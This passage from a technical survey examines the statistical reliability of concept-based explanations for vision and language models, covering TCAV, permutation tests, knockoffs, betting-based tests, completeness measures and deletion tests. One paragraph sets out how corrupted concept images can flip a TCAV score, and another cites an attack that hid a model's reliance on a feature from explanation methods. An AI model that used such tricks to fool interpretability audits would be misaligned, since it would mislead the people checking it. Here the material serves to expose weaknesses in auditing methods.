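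Their own method, RCAV, changes both the score and the test. It moves the activations a fixed distance along the CAV and records whether the probability of the class label rises, instead of taking the slope. For the test, it shuffles the labels that mark which images show the concept, trains a CAV on the shuffled data and computes its score. It repeats this 500 times, and the p-value is the share of shuffled CAVs whose scores are at least as far from neutral as the real CAV's. The false positive rate was 5% for colours and 13% for textures, and 0% for both after correction.

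The t-test checks whether the average score is far from 0.5 relative to its standard error. The permutation test checks whether the score is unusual among the scores of meaningless CAVs, which vary much more. Pfau and colleagues found that the scores of shuffled CAVs do not follow a normal distribution and that the t-test underestimates their variance.

They also tried each score with each test. These are the false positive rates for textures and sharks, without correction:

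| Test | TCAV's score | RCAV's score |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Comparison with random directions | 80% | 40% |
| Permutation test | 60% | 13% |

Replacing the t-test with a permutation test helps a lot, but TCAV's own score still gives 60%. This may be because shuffling creates directions that don't correspond to anything the network represents. A network that distinguishes stripes from dots will have a distinctive direction for stripes, even if it never uses them to recognise sharks. The permutation test can therefore reject a meaningless CAV more reliably than a meaningful one that the network doesn't use.

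The 0% also rests on little data. The experiments seem to have used three textures and four colours, each tested at five layers, for a total of 35 tests. Even if these were independent, 35 tests without a false positive would be compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 8%. Nobody knows whether GoogLeNet ignores texture when it recognises sharks. Pfau and colleagues chose pairs that seemed unrelated, and acknowledge that they had no ground truth. An untrained network would provide ground truth, but they note that CAVs are often less accurate in untrained networks, so results from one might not apply to trained networks.

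Another experiment did have a known answer. They trained a network on images of lymph nodes after raising the contrast of the cancerous tissue, so that it could learn to rely on contrast. They then changed the contrast of the test images by 3% and recorded how much each prediction moved. RCAV correctly picked the more sensitive of two images 92% of the time, compared with 45% for TCAV's slope and 50% for guessing. At three other layers, TCAV reached 68% to 70%, still below RCAV. This supports RCAV's way of measuring sensitivity, but it doesn't test whether RCAV can reject a concept that the network ignores.

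A test can also go wrong because a CAV can encode concepts other than the one it is named after. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained networks on artificial images of coloured, textured shapes. In one dataset, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally common. In another, only triangles could be red. For the class "striped triangles", only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers in the first network, but in the second network "red" did too. The second network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it probably did not use red, though redness could still have raised the output a little. The directions for "red" and "triangle" had become similar, so a step towards one was partly a step towards the other. Shuffling the labels would not reveal this problem, because the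 "red" CAV is meaningful.

### Making the score more stable

TCAV's score also changes from run to run. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that an analyst may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They proved, under mild assumptions, that if the concept examples are fixed and the number N of random examples increases, the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to 1/N. They confirmed this in experiments on image, tabular and text data, and on models that combine images with text. In most settings, however, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as N grew.

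This happens because the score counts only the signs of the slopes. Suppose the slope for one photograph has a true value μ, and our estimate is normally distributed around μ with variance σ²/N, where N is the number of examples. The estimate is then positive with probability Φ(√N·μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ is 0.04σ, this probability is 66% with 100 examples and almost 100% with 10,000. If μ is zero, it remains 50% however many examples we collect. Because all the photographs share one CAV, the signs of slopes near zero do not flip independently, and the flips need not cancel out.

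Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random images among several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average falls in proportion to the number of runs. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, dispute this advice. Each run then has fewer images, so each CAV is noisier and the average score drifts towards 0.5. They prefer to use all the images for a single CAV and to count the photographs more gently. For photograph i, they divide the slope Sᵢ by its standard error τᵢ, and they replace the count of positive slopes with

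score = average of Φ(κ·Sᵢ/τᵢ).

κ sets how sharply the score depends on the slope's sign. With κ = 1, a slope half a standard error above zero counts as 0.69 instead of 1, which is the probability, under the method's assumptions, that the true slope is positive. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same expected value as the average of s separate runs, and its variance is no larger. In a test on bird photographs with ten attributes and ten species, the smoothed scores varied less, while the ranking of the concepts hardly changed.

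A stable score is useful, but neither proposal solves the problem of false positives. Averaging more runs shrinks the standard error, so even more concepts become significant under the t-test. The smoothed score with κ = 1 has a similar problem because τᵢ approaches zero as the number of examples grows, so even a tiny nonzero slope ends up counting as 0 or 1. The score measures how sure we can be of the slope's sign, but an analyst who wants to leave out unimportant concepts also needs to know the slope's size.

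### Testing a hundred concepts

A valid test at the 5% level wrongly accepts an irrelevant concept 5% of the time. If an analyst tests 100 irrelevant concepts, five will pass on average. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. An explanation that lists every concept that passes will therefore almost never be empty, even though none of the concepts is relevant.

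Testing a concept in several layers increases the number of tests, and the results can differ between layers. Nicolson and colleagues found a class for which the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in another. In 5.5% of cases on their artificial images, and 2.1% on ordinary photographs, equal numbers of layers showed the concept raising and lowering the output. An analyst who reports only the layer with the most striking result has not corrected for the other tests.

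The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 100 concepts, each p-value must be below 0.0005, and the chance of any false finding is at most 5%. Kim and colleagues apply this correction with a divisor of only two. A large divisor makes the test miss more of the concepts that the network does use. It also takes more computation, since a permutation test needs at least 2,000 shuffles before a single match gives a p-value as low as 0.0005.

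A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among all findings (an empty list counts as zero). Suppose the network uses ten concepts and the analyst tests them along with 100 irrelevant ones. At the 5% level, about five of the irrelevant concepts will pass, so even if all ten relevant ones pass too, about a third of the list will be wrong. Holding the rate at 10% would limit the wrong share to a tenth on average. When every concept is irrelevant, any non-empty list is entirely wrong. A method that holds the rate at 10% must then return an empty list at least 90% of the time, which is the abstention we want.

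Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, control this rate by giving every concept a fake twin. The twin, called a knockoff, is a made-up score that has the same statistical relationships with the other concepts as the original does. The procedure that generates it never looks at the class label, so the twin has no information about the label beyond what the real scores already contain. They then fit a linear model that predicts the label from the real scores and the knockoffs together, with a penalty that pushes weak coefficients to zero. For each concept j they compute

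Wⱼ = |coefficient of the concept| − |coefficient of its knockoff|.

If a concept is irrelevant, it is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of concepts with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones have W at or above t. The method looks for the smallest t at which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t)

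is no greater than the target rate, and it selects the concepts with W ≥ t. For a target of 10%, it could select 20 concepts if one fell on the negative side, since 2/20 is 0.1. The formula also has an awkward consequence for short explanations. Even if no concept falls on the negative side, the numerator is 1, so the method has to select at least ten concepts or none. A network that relies on three concepts would get either an empty list or a list with at least seven errors.

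Xu and colleagues tested the method on photographs of faces, with artificial labels generated from a few randomly chosen concepts. The method's false discovery rate stayed below the 10% target, whereas that of ordinary sparse regression exceeded it in most cases. On real labels, however, the method still selected more than 80% of the concepts when they were learned in standard ways. When the task was to recognise coloured digits, it selected colour and brightness, which should be irrelevant. Xu and colleagues explain that learned concepts nearly always have some relationship with the label, and the method treats a concept as unimportant only if its coefficient is exactly zero. When they added a training penalty that favours fewer concepts, the method dropped colour and brightness. This penalty changes the concepts, so it does not help explain an existing network.

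The larger problem is that the method tests whether a concept predicts the true label, and the network may not use that concept. "Long muzzle" may help distinguish wolves from huskies, so it could pass the test even though the wolf classifier used only snow. To explain a network, the test has to use the network's output instead of the true label.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, test the output of a fixed network directly. They formulate three null hypotheses about a concept:

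- **Global:** across all images, the output is statistically independent of the concept's score.
- **Global conditional:** the output is independent of the concept's score once we know the scores of all the other concepts.
- **Local conditional:** for one particular image, suppose we already know the scores of a few other concepts. Learning this concept's score as well does not change the distribution of outputs we would expect.

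Tests of the first two hypotheses can give different results. The output for "dog" may depend on the score for "stick", because dogs often carry sticks, but "stick" may add nothing once we know the picture contains a tail and paws. To test the third hypothesis, Teneggi and Sulam sample activations that match the image on the few known concepts, and others that also match it on the concept being tested. They run both sets through the head and compare the outputs.

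Their tests work like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The bettor starts with a wealth of K₀ = 1, and after each round the wealth becomes

Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ · (1 + vₜκₜ),

where vₜ is the fraction staked and κₜ is a payoff between −1 and 1 (unrelated to the κ in α-TCAV). In the global test, a round uses two images. The bettor compares the real pairs of output and concept score with the pairs obtained by swapping the two concept scores. A function learned from earlier rounds rates how strongly each pair resembles real data, and the payoff is positive if the real pairs get the higher rating. If the output is independent of the concept, swapping makes no difference on average, so the game is fair and nobody can expect to profit from it.

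The test rejects the null hypothesis when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% test. In a fair game that starts at 1, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The analyst can therefore check the wealth after every round and stop once it reaches the threshold. Repeatedly checking an ordinary p-value in this way would inflate the error rate.

The concepts can also be ranked by how quickly the wealth grows. If the bettor always stakes half of the wealth, a payoff of 0.4 in every round increases it by 20% each time, and it passes 20 after 17 rounds. With a payoff of 0.1, it takes 62 rounds. To control the false discovery rate over 20 concepts at 5%, the wealth must reach 400 for the first concept, 200 for the second, about 133 for the third, and so on.

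Teneggi and Sulam trained a network to count coloured digits, an artificial task with known answers, and tested which digit counts affected its prediction for red threes. They built the images so that blue twos and purple sevens were unrelated to red threes, and the global test kept false positives for both within the 5% limit. The local test correctly found that the number of green fives mattered only in images that contained orange threes. A heat map highlighted only the red threes in every case.

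The results on real photographs are harder to interpret. For each of ten kinds of animal, the experiment tested the ten most common attributes and ten that the animal does not have, using eight models that connect images with text. The F1 score, which compared each method's ten top-ranked concepts with the attributes listed for the animal, averaged 0.65 for the global test, 0.57 for the conditional test and 0.53 for a linear model trained on the concept scores. Picking ten of the 20 attributes at random would average 0.5, so the conditional test did only slightly better than chance. The low score may not mean that the test is wrong, because a model can use attributes the animal lacks, for example by treating the absence of stripes as evidence for "horse".

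The local test reached 0.93 on bird photographs, but under easier conditions. Teneggi and Sulam used human annotations in place of the models' own concept scores, and compared present attributes that were especially typical of the species with randomly selected absent ones. Another set of photographs had no annotations, so they could check only whether the eight models agreed. Pairs of models agreed on a concept about 71% of the time, compared with about 96% for the birds.

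These tests have the statistical guarantees that TCAV's t-test lacks, as long as their sampling is accurate. But the guarantees concern dependence, which is weaker than use. Teneggi and Sulam point out that the output of a linear head can depend on a concept even when the head's weights are orthogonal to the concept's direction. Similarly, if most wolves in a collection stand in snow, the wolf classifier's output will depend on the score for "pointed ears", and the global test will rightly reject independence. The conditional test could then exclude "pointed ears", since its score should add little once we know the score for "snow", but only if "snow" is in the vocabulary.

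### Missed concepts and corrupted examples

A concept that fails a test may still be one the network uses. In one of Teneggi and Sulam's artificial experiments, the conditional test never detected a relevant concept with a linear kernel (a way of comparing data points), no matter how strong the concept's effect was, but it did with a different kernel. RCAV's permutation test can miss concepts near the end of the network. If the head is linear, every shuffled CAV also gets an extreme score, so the p-value is 1 even for the concept that matters most. Conditional tests can also miss duplicate concepts. If the vocabulary contains both "snow" and "white ground" and their scores always match, each is redundant given the other, and the test may drop both.

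An analyst who drops a concept for lack of evidence can therefore say that the test did not find an effect, but not that there is none. To show that the network does not use a concept, the analyst would have to choose the smallest effect that matters and reject the hypothesis that the true effect is at least that large. None of the tests described here does this. They also examine only the concepts in the vocabulary, so they can reject all of them without showing what the network used instead.

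All the tests that rely on CAVs assume that the example images are well chosen. Schnoor and colleagues compared two ways of choosing them for the bird attributes: pooling all birds with and without the attribute, and comparing birds within each species. The share of positive slopes sometimes differed considerably between the two, because an attribute's direction can reflect the species that tend to have it. Nicolson and colleagues likewise found, with images of skin lesions, that the choice of negative examples can substantially change what a CAV means.

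Someone who wants a particular result can manipulate the TCAV score by changing the concept images. One common method computes the CAV by subtracting the average activation of the random images from that of the concept images. Suppose the head is linear and the slope of the "zebra" output along the original "striped" CAV is 1, so the TCAV score is also 1. An attacker replaces a fifth of the striped images with images whose zebra output is lower by 6 on average than that of the images they replace. This lowers the slope by 1.2, to −0.2, and the TCAV score drops from 1 to 0. The score would now suggest that stripes count against "zebra", although the network has not changed. An attacker could also make an irrelevant concept such as "grass" look important by adding photographs of zebras to its examples.

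Repeating the analysis with new random batches would not expose either trick, because every run would use the same corrupted images. A permutation test would not expose them either, because the corrupted images still differ systematically from the others and the resulting CAV is a meaningful but mislabeled direction. An auditor would have to inspect the concept images or collect a new set independently.

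## What happens when the vocabulary lacks the feature the model used?

A short calculation shows how a missing concept can escape notice. Suppose the wolf classifier computes

score = 3 × snow + 0.5 × thick fur,

where each concept is 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, and predicts "wolf" when the score is above 1.5. Snow decides every prediction, because fur alone can never carry the score across the threshold. The analyst's vocabulary contains "thick fur" but not "snow".

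Half of the photographs show snow. Thick fur appears in 90% of the snowy photographs and 10% of the others. The analyst runs a linear regression to find the weight on fur that best reproduces the score. Photographs with thick fur have an average score of 0.5 + 3 × 0.9 = 3.2, because nine in ten of them also show snow. Photographs without it average 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. The regression therefore gives fur a weight of 2.9 and explains 72% of the variance in the scores. But changing only the fur in a photograph would move the score by just 0.5. The other 2.4 comes from snow, which the regression attributes to fur because the two usually occur together.

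The table shows the same calculation for other collections of photographs. Every row uses the same classifier, so the true effect of fur is always 0.5.

| Thick fur in snowy photographs | Thick fur in other photographs | Weight on fur | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 3% |
| 90% | 10% | 2.9 | 72% |
| 100% | 0% | 3.5 | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | −1.9 | 53% |

If the missing concept is unrelated to the listed ones, the listed concepts get the correct weights but the fit is poor, so the analyst can see that something is missing. If it is closely related to them, they get weight that belongs to the missing concept, and the fit is good even though the weights are wrong. When fur and snow always occur together, for example, the analyst can't detect the gap from the photographs alone and would have to change one without changing the other.

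The errors on individual photographs are more informative than the average error. In the 90%/10% collection, the regression is off by 0.3 on 90% of the photographs and by 2.7 on the other 10%, which show either a thick-furred animal without snow or a thin-furred one in snow. A method that withheld its explanation whenever the error exceeded 1 would abstain on exactly that 10%, and an analyst who looked through those photographs might well suspect that the model uses snow. For the remaining 90%, the method would still attribute the prediction to fur.

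### How much of the prediction can the concepts recover?

The completeness score of Yeh and colleagues measures the fraction of the network's above-chance accuracy that the concept scores preserve. Suppose the wolf classifier is always right on the 90%/10% collection. Guessing "wolf" only when the fur is thick would be right 90% of the time. Chance accuracy is 50%, so the completeness score is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, even though the vocabulary lacks the one concept that decides the predictions.

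Adding more irrelevant concepts raises the score further. If three parts of the animal each appear in 90% of snowy photographs and 10% of the others, and are otherwise independent, a majority vote among them correctly identifies whether a photograph is snowy 97% of the time, which gives a completeness of 0.94.

The score also depends on the decoder, the function that turns concept scores back into activations. The score is defined using the best possible decoder, but in practice Yeh and colleagues train one with two layers and 500 hidden units. They leave the network's own head unchanged, partly to save computation and partly so that the measure reflects the network they want to explain. The decoder's input can be large even when there are few concepts. In an image network with 49 positions in the chosen layer, each concept gets a score at every position, so ten concepts supply 490 numbers.

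A flexible decoder can use patterns that no reader of the explanation would notice. Suppose falling snow pushes the fur detector's score close to 0.5, while the score in other photographs is near 0 or 1. A decoder with a hidden layer can learn that a middling fur score indicates snow. The completeness score rises, but the user sees only "thick fur: 0.5". A decoder that is too simple can miss information that the concept scores contain.

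It would help to report completeness for a simple and a flexible decoder, and again for a vocabulary of random concepts. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Yan and colleagues that CBMs can reach similar accuracy when random words replace the concepts. If that happens, a high score is weak evidence that the vocabulary contains the right concepts.

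The choice of decoder may matter less when a method discovers its own concepts. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) ran five discovery methods on a standard image network, with 5, 25 or 50 concepts each. They trained new heads to predict the network's outputs from the concept scores. These heads reduced the error by at most about 9% compared with decoding the activations and using the original head. But the discovery methods mostly choose their concepts to reconstruct the activations, and a list of concepts that people wrote beforehand doesn't have that advantage.

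Kůr and colleagues also point out that Yeh and colleagues' completeness score measures accuracy against the true labels, whereas an explanation should recover the network's outputs. If the network and the decoder are each right on 80% of photographs but err on different ones, completeness is 1 even though they disagree on 40%. Kůr and colleagues instead measure the smallest average error with which any function of the concept scores can reproduce the network's output. For the fur example, this error is 0.9 on a score that runs from 0 to 3.5.

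A stricter condition is that the input gives no further information about the label once we know the concept scores, or I(X; Y | C) = 0, where X is the input, Y the label and C the concept scores. Yeh and colleagues make a similar assumption, that the scores of a complete set of concepts are a sufficient statistic for the network's output. In the fur example, the prediction carries one bit of information because "wolf" and "husky" are equally likely. Knowing about the fur still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the condition fails.

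As with the knockoff method, Y has to be the network's output, not the true label. Even then, the condition only concerns the information that concepts carry about the output, so it can hold when the network barely uses them. It holds in the 100%/0% collection, where thick fur predicts the output perfectly but barely affects it.

A vocabulary may need to be very large to recover most predictions. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) reports how often a model using concepts drawn at random from a list of 4,751 chose the same label as CLIP. Agreement was 69% with 250 concepts, 89% with 1,000 and 93% with the whole list. Some of the gain presumably comes from concepts that CLIP uses and some from stand-ins like fur, but the agreement rate doesn't show how much comes from each.

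### Reporting the remainder for each prediction

Completeness describes a whole collection of inputs, but a user wants to know whether the concepts account for a particular prediction. An SAE makes it possible to check this directly, because it reconstructs the activations h as ĥ, and the difference ε = h − ĥ is the part that its dictionary could not express. If the head is linear with weights w, the output splits exactly into a constant, one term for each active feature and a remainder w·ε. If the head f is nonlinear, the analyst can run it on both h and ĥ and report f(h) − f(ĥ), which takes one extra pass through the head.

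Many explanations omit this last term. Kůr and colleagues stress that contributions calculated from ĥ explain the output f(ĥ), which may differ from the network's actual output. The contributions can sum exactly to f(ĥ) and still explain none of that difference.

The length of ε is a poor measure of its effect on the output. If w has length 3 and ε has length 1, the remainder can contribute anything from −3 to 3. In the wolf classifier, snow's total contribution is 3. Kůr and colleagues proved that for heads of this kind the average output error is at most the length of w times the average reconstruction error. In their tests, the actual error was about a quarter of this limit at the last layer before the head, and about a tenth one step earlier, because most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that hardly affect the head's output. These results are averages, so they don't guarantee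 a small error for any particular image.

Averages can also hide a missing concept. A common measure of SAE quality is the recovered loss,

1 − (L(ĥ) − L(h)) / (L(0) − L(h)),

where L is the network's prediction loss with the rebuilt activations, the original ones or zeros. De Santis and colleagues use it to decide which rarely active features to discard, and they allow the recovered loss to fall by about 1%. This saves a lot of labelling. But a feature that decides one prediction in a thousand would hardly affect the average, so the procedure could discard the only concept that explains that prediction.

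Some recent models report the remainder as part of every prediction. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. Just before the last layer, a module splits the activations into three parts:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual.

The known concepts come from a library of more than 33,000 that the company compiled from its training text. The unknown concepts are directions the model learned without labels, and the residual is whatever remains. Because the last layer is linear, the score of each output token splits exactly into the same three parts. A user can therefore see how much of the score comes from outside the named concepts.

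The contributions of the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the residual always add up exactly to the score, even if the vocabulary is useless, because the residual is defined as the difference. The relative size of these parts is what matters. Madsen and colleagues report that the share of the score that comes from concepts grows as they train larger models, but they count known and unknown concepts together. If the known concepts contribute 1, the unknown ones 8 and the residual 1, the concept share is 90%, although a person could name the concepts behind only 10% of the score. The known share is therefore more useful for deciding when to abstain.

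Separating known from unknown concepts also brings back the problem of credit. Training penalises correlation between the two parts to keep them from carrying the same information. But in the wolf classifier, the true contributions of fur and snow are correlated. The only way to split the score into a multiple of fur and a remainder uncorrelated with fur is the one the regression found, which gives fur a weight of 2.9. This kind of penalty could therefore make a named concept absorb part of the effect of an unnamed one. Other parts of the training may counteract this, and one could check by building a small model with a known missing concept.

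CBMs can have a similar extra path that passes information to the label, bypassing the concepts. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that this path makes up for an incomplete vocabulary but is inscrutable and prone to leakage.

### Erasing the whole vocabulary

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) use another check for single predictions. They erase every concept in the vocabulary from an image's activations and rerun the head. If the label stays the same, the vocabulary cannot explain that prediction, and they exclude the image. This test would detect the problem when snow is missing from the vocabulary, because erasing "thick fur" from a snowy photograph lowers the score only from 3.5 to 3, and the classifier still predicts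 "wolf".

Canizales and colleagues explained only images that passed under every erasure method they used, which amounts to abstaining on the rest. Coverage depends on the vocabulary and the erasure method. For CLIP with 50 concepts, 87.5% of images passed under one method and fewer than half passed under each of the other two. With 150 concepts, at least 75% passed under each method. Because an image had to pass under every method, coverage may have been lower than any of these figures.

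Images may also pass for the wrong reason. CLIP's activations here have 512 dimensions, and erasing 150 directions could change many predictions whatever those directions represent. Erasing 150 random directions would show how many predictions change anyway. The method with the highest pass rate also removes everything that correlates with a concept's label. If it erased "thick fur" from the wolf classifier's activations, it would also erase much of the information about snow, and the vocabulary would seem adequate.

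### The same model, explained with different photographs

In the table of fur weights, the classifier stays the same and only the photographs differ, yet the weight ranges from −1.9 to 3.5. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found the same sort of instability in real explanations. They took a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene and explained it twice, each time with a different collection of concept-labelled photographs. One of their methods, much like the one for fur, regressed the network's predictions on the labelled concepts. The top concepts for "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink with one collection, but were "plaything" and "road" with the other.

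Other methods had the same problem. When Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 neurons with both collections, 60 received very different names. CAVs for the same concept pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1, even though each CAV detected its concept well within its own collection. The researchers suspect that differences in the collections' contents caused this. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the photographs in one collection and 0.5% in the other.

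Missing concepts could account for part of this. If the wolf analyst had both "snow" and "thick fur", the regression would return weights of 3 and 0.5 in any collection where the two do not always go together. Large differences in the weights between collections are therefore a warning that the vocabulary may lack a concept, even if the analyst does not know which one. Labelling errors and a non-linear network can also shift the weights, so these differences do not prove that a concept is missing.

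A second finding cast doubt on the concepts, because many were harder to recognise than the scenes they were used to explain. If a network recognises a bathroom by its toilet, we would expect toilets to be easier to recognise. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers for the concepts and compared them with the network's performance on the scenes, using average precision adjusted for how common each category is. Bathrooms scored 43%, and the five concepts that contributed most to the explanation of "bathroom" all scored lower: toilet 40%, shower 19%, countertop 13%, bathtub 11% and screen door 10%. All ten scenes they examined in this way had at least one concept among their top five that scored lower than the scene. Across the whole vocabulary, the median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. For the bird photographs, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species.

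A concept being hard to learn is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that an explanation using it is wrong. A network could combine many weak signals, none of which is enough to recognise a toilet reliably. The linear classifiers also used activations from a different network, although the researchers saw no significant difference when they switched to one trained on scenes. The researchers treat ease of learning as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

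Their third finding shows a limit to solving the problem by adding concepts. They asked 125 people to mark which concepts were present in a photograph and to guess the network's label from four options. Participants found 72% of the concepts present when the list had eight entries, and 57% when it had 32. Most preferred explanations with eight to 32 concepts, and only 6% preferred 64. With eight concepts, participants guessed the label correctly about 65% of the time, hardly better than people who saw only example images, who were right 60% of the time.

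The vocabulary can still be larger than the list of concepts people can read, because a method can search thousands of concepts and show only the ten that matter most for one prediction. The omitted concepts become part of the remainder, so the explanation should also give their combined contribution.

Later work has largely stopped relying on concept lists fixed in advance. Canizales and colleagues rank candidate concepts by how strongly the network's activations respond to them. For CLIP, this ranking needed 150 concepts to reach the 75% pass rate, while ranking the same candidates by how common the words are in image captions needed 650. De Santis and colleagues take the concepts themselves from the network. They train an SAE on its activations, have GPT-4.1 name the features and label up to 1,000 images for each, and train a CBM on those labels. With the same number of concepts per decision,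 these models were consistently more accurate than earlier CBMs.

This makes the vocabulary more likely to cover what the network uses, but a concept can still be missing if the SAE fails to represent it or GPT-4.1 gives it the wrong name. De Santis and colleagues regard each name as only a hypothesis about the feature, so they train a new concept layer on the labelled images instead of using the SAE's features directly. The result is a new model that computes its predictions in its own way, so an explanation of it need not hold for the original network.

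### When one of the rules has to win

Some methods cannot report a gap at all, because they divide all of their confidence among the explanations on offer. Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, present one called FLUENT, which explains image labels with rules written by experts. For a green metallic sweat bee, the rule requires a green head and thorax and pollen on the hind legs, and excludes a fuzzy body and dense hair on the hind legs. Separate classifiers predict which concepts are present, and each rule r gets a raw score

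w(r) = P(predicted label | class of r) × Σ ∏ P(predicted concept | true concept) · P(true concept).

The product is over the concepts that the rule mentions, and the sum is over all combinations of them that satisfy the rule. The score is high if the predictions are what one would expect when the rule holds, given how often each classifier errs. FLUENT then divides each score by the total of all the scores and presents the highest-scoring rule, with its share of the total as the confidence.

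FLUENT assumes that every image satisfies exactly one of the supplied rules. Suppose there are two rules, and a photograph of a beetle gives them raw scores of 0.002 and 0.0005. Both rules fit badly, but dividing each score by their sum gives confidences of 80% and 20%, the same as for scores of 0.2 and 0.05. Mirhaji and colleagues acknowledge that FLUENT does not detect images that no rule covers, and they warn against using its confidence as a threshold for showing explanations. With one of their networks, the average confidence on bee photographs was 96.7%, but the chosen rule was right 85.8% of the time.

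A minimum raw score would allow FLUENT to report that no rule fits. The minimum would have to differ between rules, because each additional concept multiplies the score by another fraction. If every concept is present half the time and every classifier is right 90% of the time, each matching concept contributes a factor of 0.45 and each contradicted concept a factor of 0.05. Ignoring the label factor, a rule that requires eight concepts scores 0.0017 when all eight match, while a rule that requires two scores 0.0225 even when one of them is contradicted. Dividing each raw score by the highest score the rule could have received would be fairer, giving 1 for the first rule and 0.11 for the second. One could then choose the cut-off on labelled images, including some that satisfy no rule, and report the coverage.

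Even so, the rule would explain the image rather than the network. Mirhaji and colleagues state that it is "not a reconstruction of the classifier's internal decision process". FLUENT uses the classifier's label and its known error rates, but nothing about how it reached that label. On artificial images, one weak classifier was right 39.0% of the time, while the chosen rule's class was right 85.3% of the time. So for at least 46% of the images, FLUENT accompanied the classifier's label with a rule for a different class. It could easily withhold the explanation in these cases. But if a classifier reached the correct label from the background, the right rule would fit the image well and pass both checks.

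## Do the listed concepts reproduce the model's output?

If an explanation is faithful to a network, we should be able to work out the network's output from it. For example, the wolf classifier computes 3 × snow + 0.5 × thick fur. An explanation that gives snow an importance of 3 and thick fur 0.5 leads to the correct score, 3.5, for a thick-furred wolf in snow. Swapping the two importances also gives 3.5, so we can't use this photograph to tell which explanation is faithful. For a thin-furred wolf in snow, however, the swapped version gives 0.5, while the network's score is 3.

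The rule we just applied, which multiplies each concept score by its importance and adds up the results, is a surrogate for the network. The further its output is from the network's, the less faithful the explanation. Of the eight earlier evaluations that Kumar and Ahuja list, only two use a surrogate. The other six delete concepts, which measures something else.

### Deleting the most important concepts

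In a deletion test, the researcher removes concepts in order of importance and records how fast the network's accuracy falls. A steep fall counts as evidence that the explanation ranked the right concepts first. For the thick-furred wolf in snow, removing snow first lowers the score from 3.5 to 0.5, below the threshold of 1.5, so the label changes. Removing fur first would leave a score of 3 and the same label. An insertion test starts from blank activations, adds the concepts back in order and records how fast accuracy recovers.

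These tests use only the order of the concepts. Importances of 3 and 0.5 give the same deletion curve as 3 and 2.9, although 2.9 greatly exaggerates the effect of fur.

Kumar and Ahuja also object that it is unclear how to remove a concept. Some researchers paint the relevant pixels grey or fill them in with plausible background, and others set weights or concept scores to zero. But a score of zero doesn't always mean that the concept is absent. Suppose the encoder represents snow as +1 when it is present and −1 when it is not, and the classifier computes 1.5 + 1.5 × snow + 0.5 × thick fur. Every photograph gets the same score as before, but setting the snow value to zero now gives 2 for the thick-furred wolf. The label stays "wolf", so snow appears to hardly matter.

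The other objection is that the altered activations may be unlike any that occur in practice. A non-linear network can behave unpredictably on such activations, so accuracy may fall even if the concept was unimportant. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack that changed a model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs, which hid its reliance on an undesirable feature from explanation methods that use such inputs.

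*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) briefly describes attempts to repair deletion tests for heat maps. ROAR retrains the model on the altered inputs, so that they no longer differ from its training data. ROAD fills the gaps with estimated content, and its developers showed that the shape of a deleted region can itself reveal the class, as a bird-shaped hole would. However, a retrained network can learn to use other evidence. If we erased snow from a collection where thick fur goes with snow 90% of the time, a retrained wolf classifier could use fur and still be right on 90% of the photographs. The test would then understate how much the original model relied on snow.

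A random control requires fewer resources. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares removing the top concepts with removing the same number of random concepts that also contributed positively to the prediction. Both removals disturb the activations, so the difference between the resulting drops is more informative than either drop alone. The control is imperfect because the top concepts probably have larger values, so removing them would disturb the activations more.

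Even a real drop in accuracy after deleting concepts can be uninformative. *FaCT* (2025) presents a model whose outputs split exactly into concept contributions, and tests these contributions by deletion. Accuracy fell sharply after only a few deletions because a small set of concepts contributes to every decision. A list headed by such concepts would do well in a deletion test for any image, but it would explain little about why a particular image got its label.

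Different versions of the test also rank concepts differently. Li and colleagues applied several versions to 200 concepts from a small Pythia model, half of them single neurons and half SAE features. Some versions removed a concept by making the smallest change to the activations that brings its value to zero, and others increased that value slightly. Li and colleagues dropped one version because its results varied too much between subsets of the data. The average rank correlation between the remaining versions was about 0.5, so two versions would put a pair of concepts in the same order about 75% of the time.

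### A surrogate simple enough for a reader

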